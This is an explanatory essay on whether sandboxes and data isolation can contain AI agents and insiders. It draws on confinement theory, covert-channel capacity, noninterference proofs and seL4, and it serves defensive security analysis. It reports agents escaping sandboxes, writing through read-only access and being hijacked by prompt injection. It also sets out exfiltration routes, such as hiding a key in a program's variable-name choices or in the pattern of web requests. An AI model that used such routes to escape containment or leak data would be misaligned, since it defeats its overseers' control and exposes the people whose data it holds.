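# Data isolation as a security boundary against AI systems and insiders

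## What isolation is and what a security boundary promises

Data isolation means keeping data, or the program that handles it, separate from anything that should not have access to it. An isolated program can still exchange information with the outside, but only along paths its owner has chosen. The practice is about as old as computing. Armed forces used it to keep secret files from people without clearance, cloud companies use it to keep customers' programs separate from each other, and developers now use it on AI agents, which are language models that run software tools in a loop until they reach a goal. People disagree about how far anyone can rely on it against a capable agent or a person who already has access.

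An insurance company might give an AI agent a copy of ten years of claim files, which contain medical histories and bank details, and ask it to write a program that spots duplicate claims. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code that the company does not trust. It needs packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that other people publish, so the company lets the sandbox connect to a package server and nothing else. The company needs to know whether it can rely on this setup to keep the claim files inside the sandbox.

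OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cloud sandboxes with internet access turned off for some tasks and an internally hosted package service that let the company's models install software. Agents broke out of this arrangement in the summer of 2026. Docker, which makes sandboxing software, offers similar controls. According to Docker, one network setting allows all outgoing traffic, one starts with no permitted destinations, and a middle one blocks everything except a standard list that includes package servers. Egress control means rules like these on what may leave an isolated environment and where it may go, and the list of permitted destinations is called an allowlist. Docker's *Policies* warns users to allow only domains they trust with their data, since a broad entry such as a public code-hosting site also allows access to whatever strangers have put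 there.

### Permission and reach

The insurer depends on two mechanisms that are easily confused. Access control determines who may read or change each file, while isolation determines which parts of a system can connect to which others. The agent needs permission to read the claims to do its job, so access control can do little more to protect them once the agent opens the first file. After that, their security depends on whether the agent has any way to send the contents elsewhere.

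Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, a design for a coding-agent sandbox on Apple computers, draws two boundaries around an agent. One faces the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs, and protects the host's other files and programs. The other faces the network. It keeps the data in the sandbox from leaving, and it also protects other people's machines from the agent. (Plenty of users have neither: in an informal survey that Prasakis ran, fewer than 40% of coding-agent users worked in a sandbox.)

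Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, explains why file isolation and network isolation need each other. An agent with open network access can send out any sensitive file it can read, such as a login key, and an agent with unrestricted access to the host's files can escape the sandbox and regain network access. Anthropic therefore limits the agent to certain folders and routes its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved destinations. In the cloud version, sensitive credentials also stay outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks each request to the code repository before attaching the real login token.

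Encryption, unlike isolation, makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. This helps when a thief takes a laptop or taps a cable, but a program that has to work on the claims needs them in readable form. Microsoft says, in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to repair, that the goal of its disk encryption is to stop anyone from obtaining the data on the disk while the device is off. That goal doesn't cover the time when the device is on and the agent is working.

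The insurer might also count on the agent's training, since developers train models to refuse to leak private data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that this guarantee is statistical, meaning it holds with some probability that depends on the input. If a model correctly refuses 99% of improper requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%. Written instructions are weaker still. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that the rule files in popular agents only guide the model's output, and that text the model reads later can override them. A block in the proxy does not depend on how the model behaves. Christodorescu and colleagues call this kind of enforcement deterministic, which is an advantage, but the word can mislead because a deterministic check can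 still be wrong, and will then repeat the same error every time.

### What counts as a boundary

A security boundary is a line between two zones of trust that a system's maker promises to enforce, so crossing it without permission counts as a defect. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft described it as a wall that code and data can't pass through unless a security policy authorizes it. Many forms of isolation come with no such promise. Microsoft's list of Windows security boundaries includes the separations between processes, between virtual machines, and around one type of application sandbox, and anything not on the list is by default not a boundary.

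If someone reports a way across a listed boundary, Microsoft intends to fix it, provided the flaw is severe enough and a fix is commercially reasonable. Because Microsoft promises only to repair reported flaws, a zero-day, which is a flaw someone uses before the maker knows about it or has a fix, can expose the insurer's files without Microsoft breaking that promise.

A boundary's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. For the insurer, it includes the sandbox software, the proxy and, less obviously, the package server. The package server has to fetch packages from somewhere, so it probably has a connection that the agent lacks. The attack surface is everything that an actor on one side can touch or send input to. It also includes the package server, which is a risk because the agent can send input to a component that the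 boundary depends on.

### The reference monitor

The classic account of what an enforcing mechanism needs comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of an expert panel. The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted actions, such as "read" or "write", in each cell.

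Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this checking:

- It must always run. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

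Anderson applied these requirements to a computer of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But GCOS handled reading and printing for the program, and most of GCOS ran with the memory check off, so the check did not always run. If GCOS itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too big to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. As evidence that the system could be tampered with, Anderson simply cited the number of test attacks that had succeeded.

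The requirement that the check always run is still easy to fail to meet. The University of Vermont, in guidance on Claude Code, notes that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through the shell, where it can start other programs. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other. The operating-system sandbox that Anthropic supplies for a person's own machine covers only shell commands, and the file tools run outside it under separate permission rules. That design can be sound, but a user who assumes the sandbox covers the whole agent is mistaken.

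Anderson also had a low opinion of test attacks as proof of safety. If a team of hired attackers gets in, the owner learns of a flaw. If the team fails, the owner learns only that the security of the system is unknown, because the outcome depends so much on who was on the team. (No team that the panel knew of had failed.)

### The range of walls

The word "sandbox" covers barriers of very different strength. The most useful thing to know about each is what the two sides still share, because an attack has to go through something shared. A sandbox's strength depends largely on whether the two sides share a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and carries out requests from every program.

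| Wall | What does the separating | What both sides still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel rules on what one program may open or call | The kernel, the hardware, any file or service that the rules allow |
| Container | One kernel that gives each group of programs its own view of files and processes | The kernel and the hardware |
| Virtual machine (VM) | A second kernel, running on simulated hardware | The hypervisor (the program that runs the VMs), its simulated devices, the physical processor and memory |
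| Micro-VM | The same, cut down to few features | The same, with less for an attacker to work on |
| Separate hardware | A different physical machine | The network, and any server that both machines use |
| Air gap | No network connection at all | People, removable media, the power supply, the room |

Sandboxes can also be built into a programming language's runtime, as in web browsers. Code in different sandboxes then shares the runtime and everything beneath it.

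Makers promise different things for containers and VMs. NIST, the US standards institute, defines containers as a form of operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging, so a container is as much a way to ship programs as a way to isolate them. Microsoft does not count its ordinary shared-kernel containers as a security boundary and advises against them where tenants may be hostile to one another. For those cases it offers containers that each run inside a VM, which it does count as a security boundary. The advantage of a micro-VM, as Prasakis puts it, is that the agent deals with its own small kernel and would have to break out of the virtual machine software to reach the host. Amazon's cloud runs customers' code in micro-VMs, and Anthropic gives each cloud session of Claude Code its own VM. Prasakis does not rank all the options, though. He accepts that containers are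 weaker than micro-VMs, but thinks the comparison with a strict process sandbox depends on which attacks one has in mind.

Separate hardware was once the normal arrangement. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, recalls that early machines served one user at a time, so operators could isolate each job. Time-sharing eroded this separation and replaced visible manual controls with invisible program controls. Money was a large part of the reason. Anderson's panel guessed that secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent, partly by eliminating duplicate computers. The panel also considered virtual machines, which already existed, but worried that they might allow too little data sharing for some uses. That worry persists in the more general question of whether one can completely seal a program that still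 does useful work, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson named the confinement problem.

Stronger isolation between an agent and its host does not restrict the agent's network access. If the insurer moves its agent from a container to a VM, the host is safer, but the package server is as exposed as before. Even an air gap can leave a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it to, such as the timing of a program's work.

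### Outsiders, insiders and agents

An insider misuses access that the organization gave for a legitimate purpose, whereas an outsider has to get in before doing any harm. Anderson made the same distinction and called the insider a "malicious user", partly to avoid pointless arguments about whether the person was a foreign spy or merely disgruntled. The usual defence at the time was to clear every user for the most secret file on the machine, which removed the internal threat only "by definition". Anderson mentions Martin and Mitchell, two American codebreakers who had defected to the Soviet Union even though they were cleared.

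Isolation protects less against insiders. A claims handler at the insurance company can read a file and remember it. An administrator can switch the sandbox off, so Microsoft counts administrators as part of Windows' trusted computing base and promises no security boundary between them and the kernel.

The AI agent resembles Anderson's malicious user more than it resembles an outsider. It has legitimate access and can write programs, which in his account lets an attacker use the computer itself as a tool for the attack. Pirch and colleagues similarly map an agent onto an operating system, with the model in place of the untrusted user and the software that runs it in place of the kernel. An agent can become a threat in two ways. It can go wrong by itself, as in the OpenAI case, where agents took what OpenAI calls dangerous actions "that no human directed". Or someone can hijack it by prompt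 injection, which is text placed in what the agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The insurer's agent reads forms that the public fills in, so anyone who files a claim can put text in front of it.

Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox, whether it was hijacked or went wrong by itself. That seems right for designing a boundary, but it leaves out too much for estimating risk. A hijacker wants the claim files and has somewhere to receive them. An agent that has gone wrong by itself may do nothing with the claims and still attack the package server because its task seems to need something outside the sandbox.

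### Three meanings of "reliable"

When people say that a boundary is reliable, they may mean that nothing ever crosses it (the absolute sense), that nothing crosses it while certain stated assumptions hold (the conditional sense), or that crossing it takes more resources than the relevant actors will spend (the economic sense). Much of the dispute over isolation comes from people switching between these senses.

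A single escape disproves the claim that a security boundary can never be crossed. Microsoft doesn't make that claim about its boundaries, and it's hard to see how anyone could justify it for a system large enough to be useful.

The reference monitor is a security boundary in the conditional sense. Anderson lists its assumptions: the system always identifies every user correctly, guards and locks protect the machines, the communication lines are safe, and the hardware works. A conditional claim can still be true after a breach if the breach happened because one of its assumptions failed. This helps engineers learn what to fix, but it is less comforting to the insurer, which loses its files either way.

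The economic sense rests on the work factor, which is the money, time or skill needed to defeat a protection. Some protections serve only to raise it. Windows, for example, shuffles the layout of a program's memory so that an attacker can't predict it. Microsoft does not by default issue a fix when someone finds a way around this, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a real boundary as well. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise defend layers of enforcement because they add to the attacker's burden. Failed test attacks are also more informative in this sense than Anderson allowed. They can't show that a system has no flaws, but if a good team worked for three months without success, that is some evidence of how much effort a similar team would need. The actor's potential gain also matters, as does the blast radius, the most damage that can follow if one component fails or turns hostile,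 so a sandbox that is good enough for fifty claims with the names removed may not be good enough for ten years of them.

Even if no boundary is perfect, the insurer may still be able to rely on its sandbox. A critic who argues otherwise starts from a claim about security in the absolute sense, which is almost certainly true, but the conclusion requires a claim in the economic sense, about the resources an escape would take. The salesman who sold the sandbox makes the opposite mistake by overstating its security. His engineers told him that the agent can't get out provided that the package server handles every request safely, but he leaves out that condition when he talks to the customer. An economic claim that was true when the insurer bought the sandbox can also become false without any change to the sandbox, if the skill needed to break it becomes easier to obtain.

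## Whether a useful system can be sealed completely

The insurer would prefer a sandbox whose seal doesn't depend on the package server. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered whether anyone could build one. He describes a program, the customer, that gives data to another program, the service, to process. Someone else owns the service. The customer needs the work done without the owner seeing the data, so it has to confine the service, which means running it so that it can pass information only to the customer.

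Here the insurer is the customer, the agent is the service, and the owner is anyone outside who would receive the claims, such as a hijacker. A service can fail its customer by doing bad work, which shows up as wrong answers, or by leaking data, which usually leaves no evidence.

Lampson wants confinement to work for any program. Confinement restricts what a program can do, whatever instructions the program contains, so it doesn't require a way to decide whether the program would leak if it ran unrestricted. No general method can decide that for arbitrary programs, because it would also solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. Lampson accepts that some programs will stop working under the restrictions.

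### The leaks

Lampson describes six leaks, plus a simpler one that he numbers zero:

- Leak 0: the service remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next calls.
- Leak 1: it writes the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory.
- Leak 2: it writes the data to a temporary file, which most programs need to be able to do, and the owner reads the file before it disappears.
- Leak 3: it sends a message to a program that the owner controls.
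- Leak 4: it encodes the data in the bill for its work, since the owner has to get a copy of the bill.
- Leak 5: it uses file locks. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so a program can signal ones and zeros just by opening and closing a file that it may only read.
- Leak 6: it varies how hard it works the machine, and another program notices the changes in speed.

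He sorts these paths into three kinds. Storage channels use anything the service can write and an outsider can later read, and they account for every leak except the bill and the changes in speed. The bill is a legitimate channel because it is meant to carry information, though not the leaked information. The load on the machine, which causes the changes in speed, is a covert channel, a term that later writers also apply to hidden storage channels.

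Lampson considered storage the easier part. For leak 5, the operating system can give the confined program its own copy of the file when somebody else wants to write to it, without the writer noticing. It is harder to find every kind of storage that an operating system keeps. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. To argue that a trustworthy operating system is possible, he treated his own examples as a complete list, which he admitted was only good enough for a plausibility argument.

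### From total isolation to a limit on leakage

Lampson's first rule is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. This would work, but he calls it "quite impractical" because the operating system is also a program, so the confined program could not request a file. Sharing the processor or memory also involves the operating system, even when the confined program makes no request, and leak 6 shows that this is enough to carry a message.

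He therefore allows calls under a rule of transitivity. If a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. The agent can call the insurer's package server, which is connected to the outside, so the server breaks this rule unless the insurer has good reason to trust it.

Legitimate and covert channels need a further rule, masking, which lets the customer determine everything that the service puts into them. The insurer could decide in advance that every run of the agent lasts six hours, uses four processors and costs $200, so that the bill and the running time reveal nothing about the claims. To enforce this, if the agent finishes after two hours, the machine must appear to be working for another four. Lampson found enforcement "conceptually straightforward" but thought it might be expensive. For customers who can accept some leakage,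 he offered the cheaper alternative of limiting how much information a channel can carry. Restricting the form of the bill, for example, can reduce leak 4 to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

### Why noise does not close a channel

Lampson argued that noise doesn't close leak 6, in which a program sends signals by speeding the machine up and slowing it down. If other programs also change the machine's speed, the receiver will misread many of the signals. But he wrote that a suitable code still gets the message through, however small the sending program's effect on the machine is, as long as it isn't zero.

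Suppose the receiver reads each signal correctly 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sender can repeat each bit and the receiver can take a majority vote. With 101 repeats the vote is wrong about 2% of the time, and with 1,001 repeats it is wrong less than once in a billion.

Repetition is a wasteful code. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that a noisy channel has a capacity, and that at any rate below this capacity some code makes errors as rare as one likes. If p is the chance of misreading a signal, the capacity in this example is

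C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per signal, or about 0.03 when p is 0.4. A good code therefore needs roughly 35 signals per bit, and about 9,000 signals for a 256-bit encryption key. The capacity falls to zero only when p is exactly one half and the signal tells the receiver nothing. Anything short of that makes the leak slower without stopping it.

### The price of closing timing channels

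In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Steven Lipner (1975) of the MITRE Corporation suggested a scheme for closing the leaks that depend on time. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, each program sees a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own activity, so it can't tell whether other programs have slowed it down. Lipner concluded that closing the storage and legitimate channels slows a system only slightly, but that closing covert channels reduces performance unreasonably and may be impossible when programs share hardware. The scheme also can't prevent a user with a wristwatch from timing a program.

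The performance loss comes largely from idle machines. Multics, an early time-sharing system, gave processor time left unused by secret programs to less secret ones, which could then measure how much was left over. According to Multicians, a website about the system, closing that channel would have meant reserving time slots for the secret programs and leaving the processor idle whenever they didn't fill them.

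Limiting a covert channel slows a system less than closing it. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, describes "fuzzy time", which randomizes the relation between the real clock and the clock that programs see. It slowed a VAX computer by only 5 to 6%. Another method runs extra programs solely to disturb the signal. It removes up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, so a leak that took four minutes would still finish in about sixteen.

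Even where such a system could be built, few customers would pay for it. Digital Equipment spent years and millions of dollars on a VAX operating system meant to earn the highest US security rating, then cancelled it in February 1990 because the expected sales didn't justify the cost. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* quotes a speech in which Dorothy Denning, a security researcher who worked for the company, told the story.

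### An exact definition of no leakage

Lampson's rules list what to block, but they don't define success in a way that anyone could prove. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied such a definition, noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One user does not interfere with another if nothing the first does changes what the second sees.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a compact version. The system is a machine that starts in a state s₀ and changes state with each action. Each action belongs to a user and returns an output to that user. For a sequence of actions α, run(s₀, α) is the state that the machine ends up in. For a user u, purge(α, u) is the same sequence without the actions of anyone who must not interfere with u. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every next action a by any user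 u,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, u)), a).

In other words, users see exactly what they would have seen if the people who must not affect them had never touched the machine.

Suppose that Hana may see the claims and Leo may not, so Hana must not interfere with Leo. The system gives every new file the next number in a single series. Leo creates a file and gets number 1, Hana creates one and gets number 2, and Leo creates another and gets number 3. If Hana hadn't created hers, Leo's second file would have been number 2. Leo's output depends on Hana's action, so the system isn't secure, and Hana (or a program running in her name) can send Leo bits by creating files or not. Giving each user a separate series removes the leak, because Leo then gets number 2 either way. Real systems had this flaw. Gligor estimates that the numbering of running programs could carry 10 to 500 bits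 per second in most systems, and recommends assigning numbers at random, which adds almost no overhead.

The equation covers infinitely many sequences, so nobody can check them one at a time. Goguen and Meseguer showed that checking single steps is enough. Rushby's version groups the states that look alike to a given user and has three conditions. The user's actions must return the same output in any two states that look alike. Any action by anyone, taken in two states that look alike, must lead to states that still look alike. An action by somebody who must not interfere with the user must leave the user's view unchanged.

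The definition only covers the outputs included in the model, so if the model leaves out how long an action takes, a system can pass the test and still leak information through timing. The definition can also be too strict. In one of Purdue's examples, the system scrambles a secret message with a secret random string and sends the result to a user without clearance. That user can't learn anything from the result, but it changes whenever the message changes, so the system fails the test.

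Rushby deals with such cases by specifying the route that information may take. His example is an encryption device for a network. The body of each message must go through the encryption unit, but the address goes through a bypass because the network has to read it. The policy allows information to get from the secret side to the public side only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Rushby adds that specifying what those two components must do is a separate problem. The insurer could similarly prove that all traffic from its sandbox goes through the proxy and still not know whether the proxy would let the claims out.

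### What the seL4 proofs cover

The developers of seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the bare essentials), have extended such proofs to working code. In 2013 they proved a version of noninterference that lets information flow along permitted routes. The proof covered the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, few enough to meet Anderson's demand that people be able to analyse the whole mechanism. Work continues on newer processors. Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors by mid-2026, and the seL4 project has announced that the company Proofcraft completed it.

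According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs depend on the correctness of the hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or work correctly, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs also apply only to certain configurations, and according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of these accounts for the hardware that controls devices' access to memory. The proofs cover every storage channel inside the kernel, including the kind that Lampson worried about overlooking, but they do not cover timing. The developers write that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute", because they apply only to the channels in the model, and real hardware has others.

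Timing channels remain because programs that share no memory still share the parts of the processor that make it fast, such as caches, which hold recently used data. One program's activity changes what is in the cache, which changes how quickly the next program runs. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains the remedy, which the seL4 researchers call time protection. The kernel divides the large caches between programs. The small ones can't be divided, so the kernel empties them whenever it switches programs. It then starts the next program only at a fixed time, because the time taken to switch could otherwise carry a signal.

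The kernel can't close every timing channel without help from the hardware. Qian Ge, who helped develop time protection, tested x86 and Arm processors and found that they had no instruction to empty some of the components that cause these channels, and sometimes no way to turn them off, so some channels were impossible to close. Cheshire, an experimental platform for the open RISC-V processor design, now has the missing features. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) says that seL4 running on a RISC-V core with a new instruction for this purpose eliminates all known timing channels of this type.

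Nobody has yet proved that time protection works. Liang explains that the proof depends on showing that, at certain times, the kernel accesses only the memory set aside for the program it is serving, and he demonstrates a method on a small part of the kernel. In September 2026 Sison reported in *Where are we with time protection* that a new approach had removed the main cause of conflicts with the existing proofs, but verification was still under way. On the hardware side, *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design has no timing channels beyond those its specification permits, and notes that people keep discovering new attacks despite years of countermeasures.

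### How fast a leak has to be before it matters

Anyone who limits a channel instead of closing it has to choose the limit. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's (1985) criteria for trusted computers, classes a channel as "high" if it carries more than 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it leaked as fast as a terminal could print. The guideline considers a maximum below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible, the system be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that its operators can detect serious leaks.

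These limits protect a large AI model much better than they protect a key. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes. A terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, is 8 trillion bits and takes about 250,000 years. The table also includes the insurer's claim files, assumed to total 10 gigabytes.

| Rate of the channel | 256-bit key | 10 gigabytes of claims | 1 terabyte of weights |
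|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 43 minutes | 25,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 2,500 years | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 3 seconds | 25 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 million bits per second | less than a millisecond | 22 hours | 3 months |

Whether a leak matters depends on the size of the secret and how long it stays valuable. Gligor, who found the Orange Book's reasons for its covert channel limits less than satisfactory, illustrates this with two systems. The first processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. In an hour, about 18 images could leak, less than 0.2% of the total, which he considers a negligible threat. The second generates 64-bit keys that are valid for eight hours. Even at 0.1 bits per second, a key would leak in under 11 minutes, so he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits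 per second, at which the key expires before all of it has leaked.

The 2,500 years in the table should give the insurer only limited reassurance, because a thief may want just one customer's record. Identifying one diagnosis from a list of 60,000 takes 16 bits, and a 14-digit bank account number takes 47. The agent can search the files and send only the valuable parts. A small secret can also give access to much more data, as when a stolen key opens a backup copy of the claims on another server. That is a good reason to keep keys and passwords out of the sandbox, as Anthropic does in its cloud sessions.

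### Air gaps and one-way links

An air gap removes the network and, if the machine has a single user, most of the sharing that leaks 5 and 6 depend on, but people can still carry things in. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on USB sticks, and the usual account is that somebody carried it in, perhaps unknowingly. The air gap relied on staff never bringing in infected media, and that assumption failed.

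Stuxnet didn't need a way back out, because its makers had built the instructions for the sabotage into it. Stealing data across an air gap is harder because the data has to get out. The same USB stick may carry it if the stick goes back and forth. Machines also give off radio waves, sound, light and heat. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a receiver at some distance could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Researchers have since used many other emissions to get data out of machines that have no network connection. Most of these demonstrations require hostile software on the machine and a receiver close by, and many of the channels are slow, so they threaten encryption keys far more than model weights. Shielding and distance weaken the signal, which makes the attack harder.

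Owners who need data to flow in only one direction can use a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no path back. A diode pointing inwards lets a protected machine receive updates but not send its secrets out through the link. A power station can use one pointing outwards to publish its readings without letting anyone send it commands. However, the sender never finds out whether a message arrived. Ordinary network software relies on acknowledgements, but adding them opens a return channel, because the receiver can send information by varying their timing. Sison describes work on seL4 that aims to enforce a one-way policy between programs on one machine while blocking such backward flows.

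An agent with "read-only" internet access can still send information out. To read a page, it has to send a request, and whoever runs the site sees which page it asked for and when. If the agent can choose among 1,024 pages, each request can carry 10 bits, so 26 requests are enough to send a 256-bit key. The site may also change something in response to a request, even if the network rules classify that request as a read. In 2026, agents wrote to a site through access that was meant only for reading.

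This also applies to the insurer's package server. If the server fetches each package from the internet when the agent requests it, it passes the agent's choices to the outside. If the insurer instead copies a collection of packages inside in advance, the requests stop at the server. However, the copies take up storage and go out of date, and a flaw in the server could still let the agent through.

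### The answer has to leave

Even with an ideal network boundary, the insurer still wants to take the program that spots duplicate claims out of the sandbox. Like Lampson's bill, this legitimate output can carry hidden data. A 50-kilobyte program contains 400,000 bits, enough for about 1,500 256-bit keys. A reviewer would probably notice a long string of random characters, but the agent can hide a key without one. Whenever it chooses between two equally good variable names, or two equally good orders for a pair of steps, the choice can carry one bit. With 256 such choices, it can hide a key in a program that works perfectly. A model can hide data in a written answer the same way, by choosing between words that fit equally well.

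Inspection does not help much against covert channels. Gligor points out that an auditor who catches someone using one generally can't tell what the message was, because the sender can encrypt it first so that it looks like noise. The same is true of a message hidden in a pattern of word choices.

Lampson's masking rule suggests that the insurer should make as many of the choices as possible. An automatic tool can rename all the variables and lay out the code in a standard way. This removes the bits hidden in the names and layout, but not those hidden in the choice of method. Or the insurer can run the program inside the sandbox and release only a list that marks each claim as a duplicate or not. For a million claims, the list could carry up to a million bits, but using them freely would produce so many wrong marks that reviewers would notice. If reviewers would overlook 100 wrong marks,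 the positions of those marks could carry more than 1,400 bits, enough for five keys. If the insurer releases only the total number of duplicates, at most 20 bits get out.

Hidden information does harm only if it reaches someone who can decode it and isn't supposed to have it. The insurer's own analysts may already see the claims, so it does no harm if they read a program with a key hidden in it. The insurer takes a risk when it publishes the code or shares it with a supplier. Running the finished program on a connected machine that holds the claims is riskier, because the program is then an untrusted service in Lampson's sense and needs to be confined as the agent was.

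### Impossible or merely expensive

Some limits on sealing a system can be proved. A system violates noninterference by definition if it sends a result that depends on a secret to someone who must learn nothing about that secret. The insurer, for example, can't publish the number of duplicate claims each year without revealing something about the claims. It also can't rely on noise to silence a channel, because by Shannon's theorem a noisy channel can still carry information reliably at any rate below its capacity.

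These results still allow a system to be useful without interfering with anyone else, if its output goes only to staff who may already see the data. Lipner suspected that shared hardware must leak through timing, but nobody has proved it, and the work on RISC-V suggests that hardware built for the purpose can close the known channels. Idle processors, local copies of packages, shielded rooms and processors with the right instructions all cost money or reduce speed, which an owner with a valuable enough secret can decide to accept.

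No amount of spending can guarantee that the list of channels is complete. A proof about the model doesn't cover channels that the model leaves out, and Lampson already doubted that anyone could list them all. A careful supplier could still offer the insurer a limit, in bits per second, on what the known channels can carry, but only an estimate of the work factor for the unknown ones.

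## The argument that a determined actor eventually gets through

A sceptic would tell the insurer not to bother estimating the work factor, because anyone who keeps attacking a boundary gets through it in the end. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Every useful system exposes some attack surface.
2. Real software always contains flaws that nobody has found yet.
3. A determined actor keeps trying.
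4. Each try has some chance of success, and that chance doesn't shrink to nothing.
5. So success is only a matter of time.

The conclusion follows if "doesn't shrink to nothing" means that the chance stays above some fixed minimum, however small, whatever happened on earlier tries. The argument applies both to an outsider trying to get in and to an agent trying to get out, even if the boundary is well built. To resist it, a critic must dispute a premise or show that "a matter of time" can mean so long that nobody needs to care.

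Security writers usually shorten the argument to the saying that the defender has to succeed every time, but the attacker only once. A famous version comes from outside computing. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in a Brighton hotel in 1984, the Provisional IRA announced that it only had to be lucky once, whereas she would have to be lucky always. People in computer security may have reached the idea independently, since by 1972 every hired team that Anderson's panel had heard of had managed to break in.

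The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in an older piece on Chinese and American espionage that attackers on the internet have the advantage partly because they can concentrate their effort. *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, similarly argues that the attack surface is too large to defend completely with the tools available until recently, and that attackers need only one gap. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, write on one page that a serious attacker "can likely" get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, and on the next that such an attacker "can always" get one. Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote the version with "always". The difference matters to the argument because "likely" leaves open that some serious attackers will fail to get one.

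### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
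|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the supplier makes the sandbox ten times harder to escape, the agent needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. That improvement does little for the insurer when each try takes little effort, and software can make many tries. The formula is the sceptic's best support, but it assumes that p, the chance of success on each try, stays the same, that tries are independent, and that nobody interrupts them.

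### Exposed does not mean open

The premise about attack surface is almost undeniable, because total isolation is impractical for almost any program that does useful work. But it is equally true of systems that differ enormously in how much they expose. If the insurer runs a live package server, the agent can send it many kinds of requests, and the server has to interpret each one. If the insurer instead copies the packages onto a read-only disk, the agent can still look for flaws in the software that reads the disk, but it has far less to work with. The chance of escape per try may be very different between the two designs.

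*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain an AI agent with strong hacking skills because there is "too much attack surface". Even giving the VM a display adds some. Schneier also concluded that using such a VM won't work. But the tester's objection is to the amount of attack surface, which the owner can often reduce, in this case by running the VM without a display.

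### When the chance falls

The premise that the chance doesn't shrink to nothing is much easier to doubt. Suppose that the owner keeps fixing flaws, so that the chance of success is 10% on the first try, 2.5% on the second and 1.1% on the third, and in general 0.1/n² on try number n. Every try still has some chance of working. But the chance of ever succeeding can't be more than the sum of the individual chances, and this sum is finite even if the tries go on forever:

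0.1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.1 × π²/6 ≈ 16.4%.

If the tries are independent, an attacker who never stops has about a 16% chance of ever getting through; the exact probability is 1 − sin(π√0.1)/(π√0.1).

The result is different if the chance declines more slowly, for example if it is 0.1/n on try n. The chance still shrinks towards zero, but the sum of the chances grows without limit, so an attacker whose tries are independent is certain to succeed eventually. The attacker has an even chance of success within roughly 530 tries but needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries to reach 99%, which would take 1.6 million years at a million tries per second.

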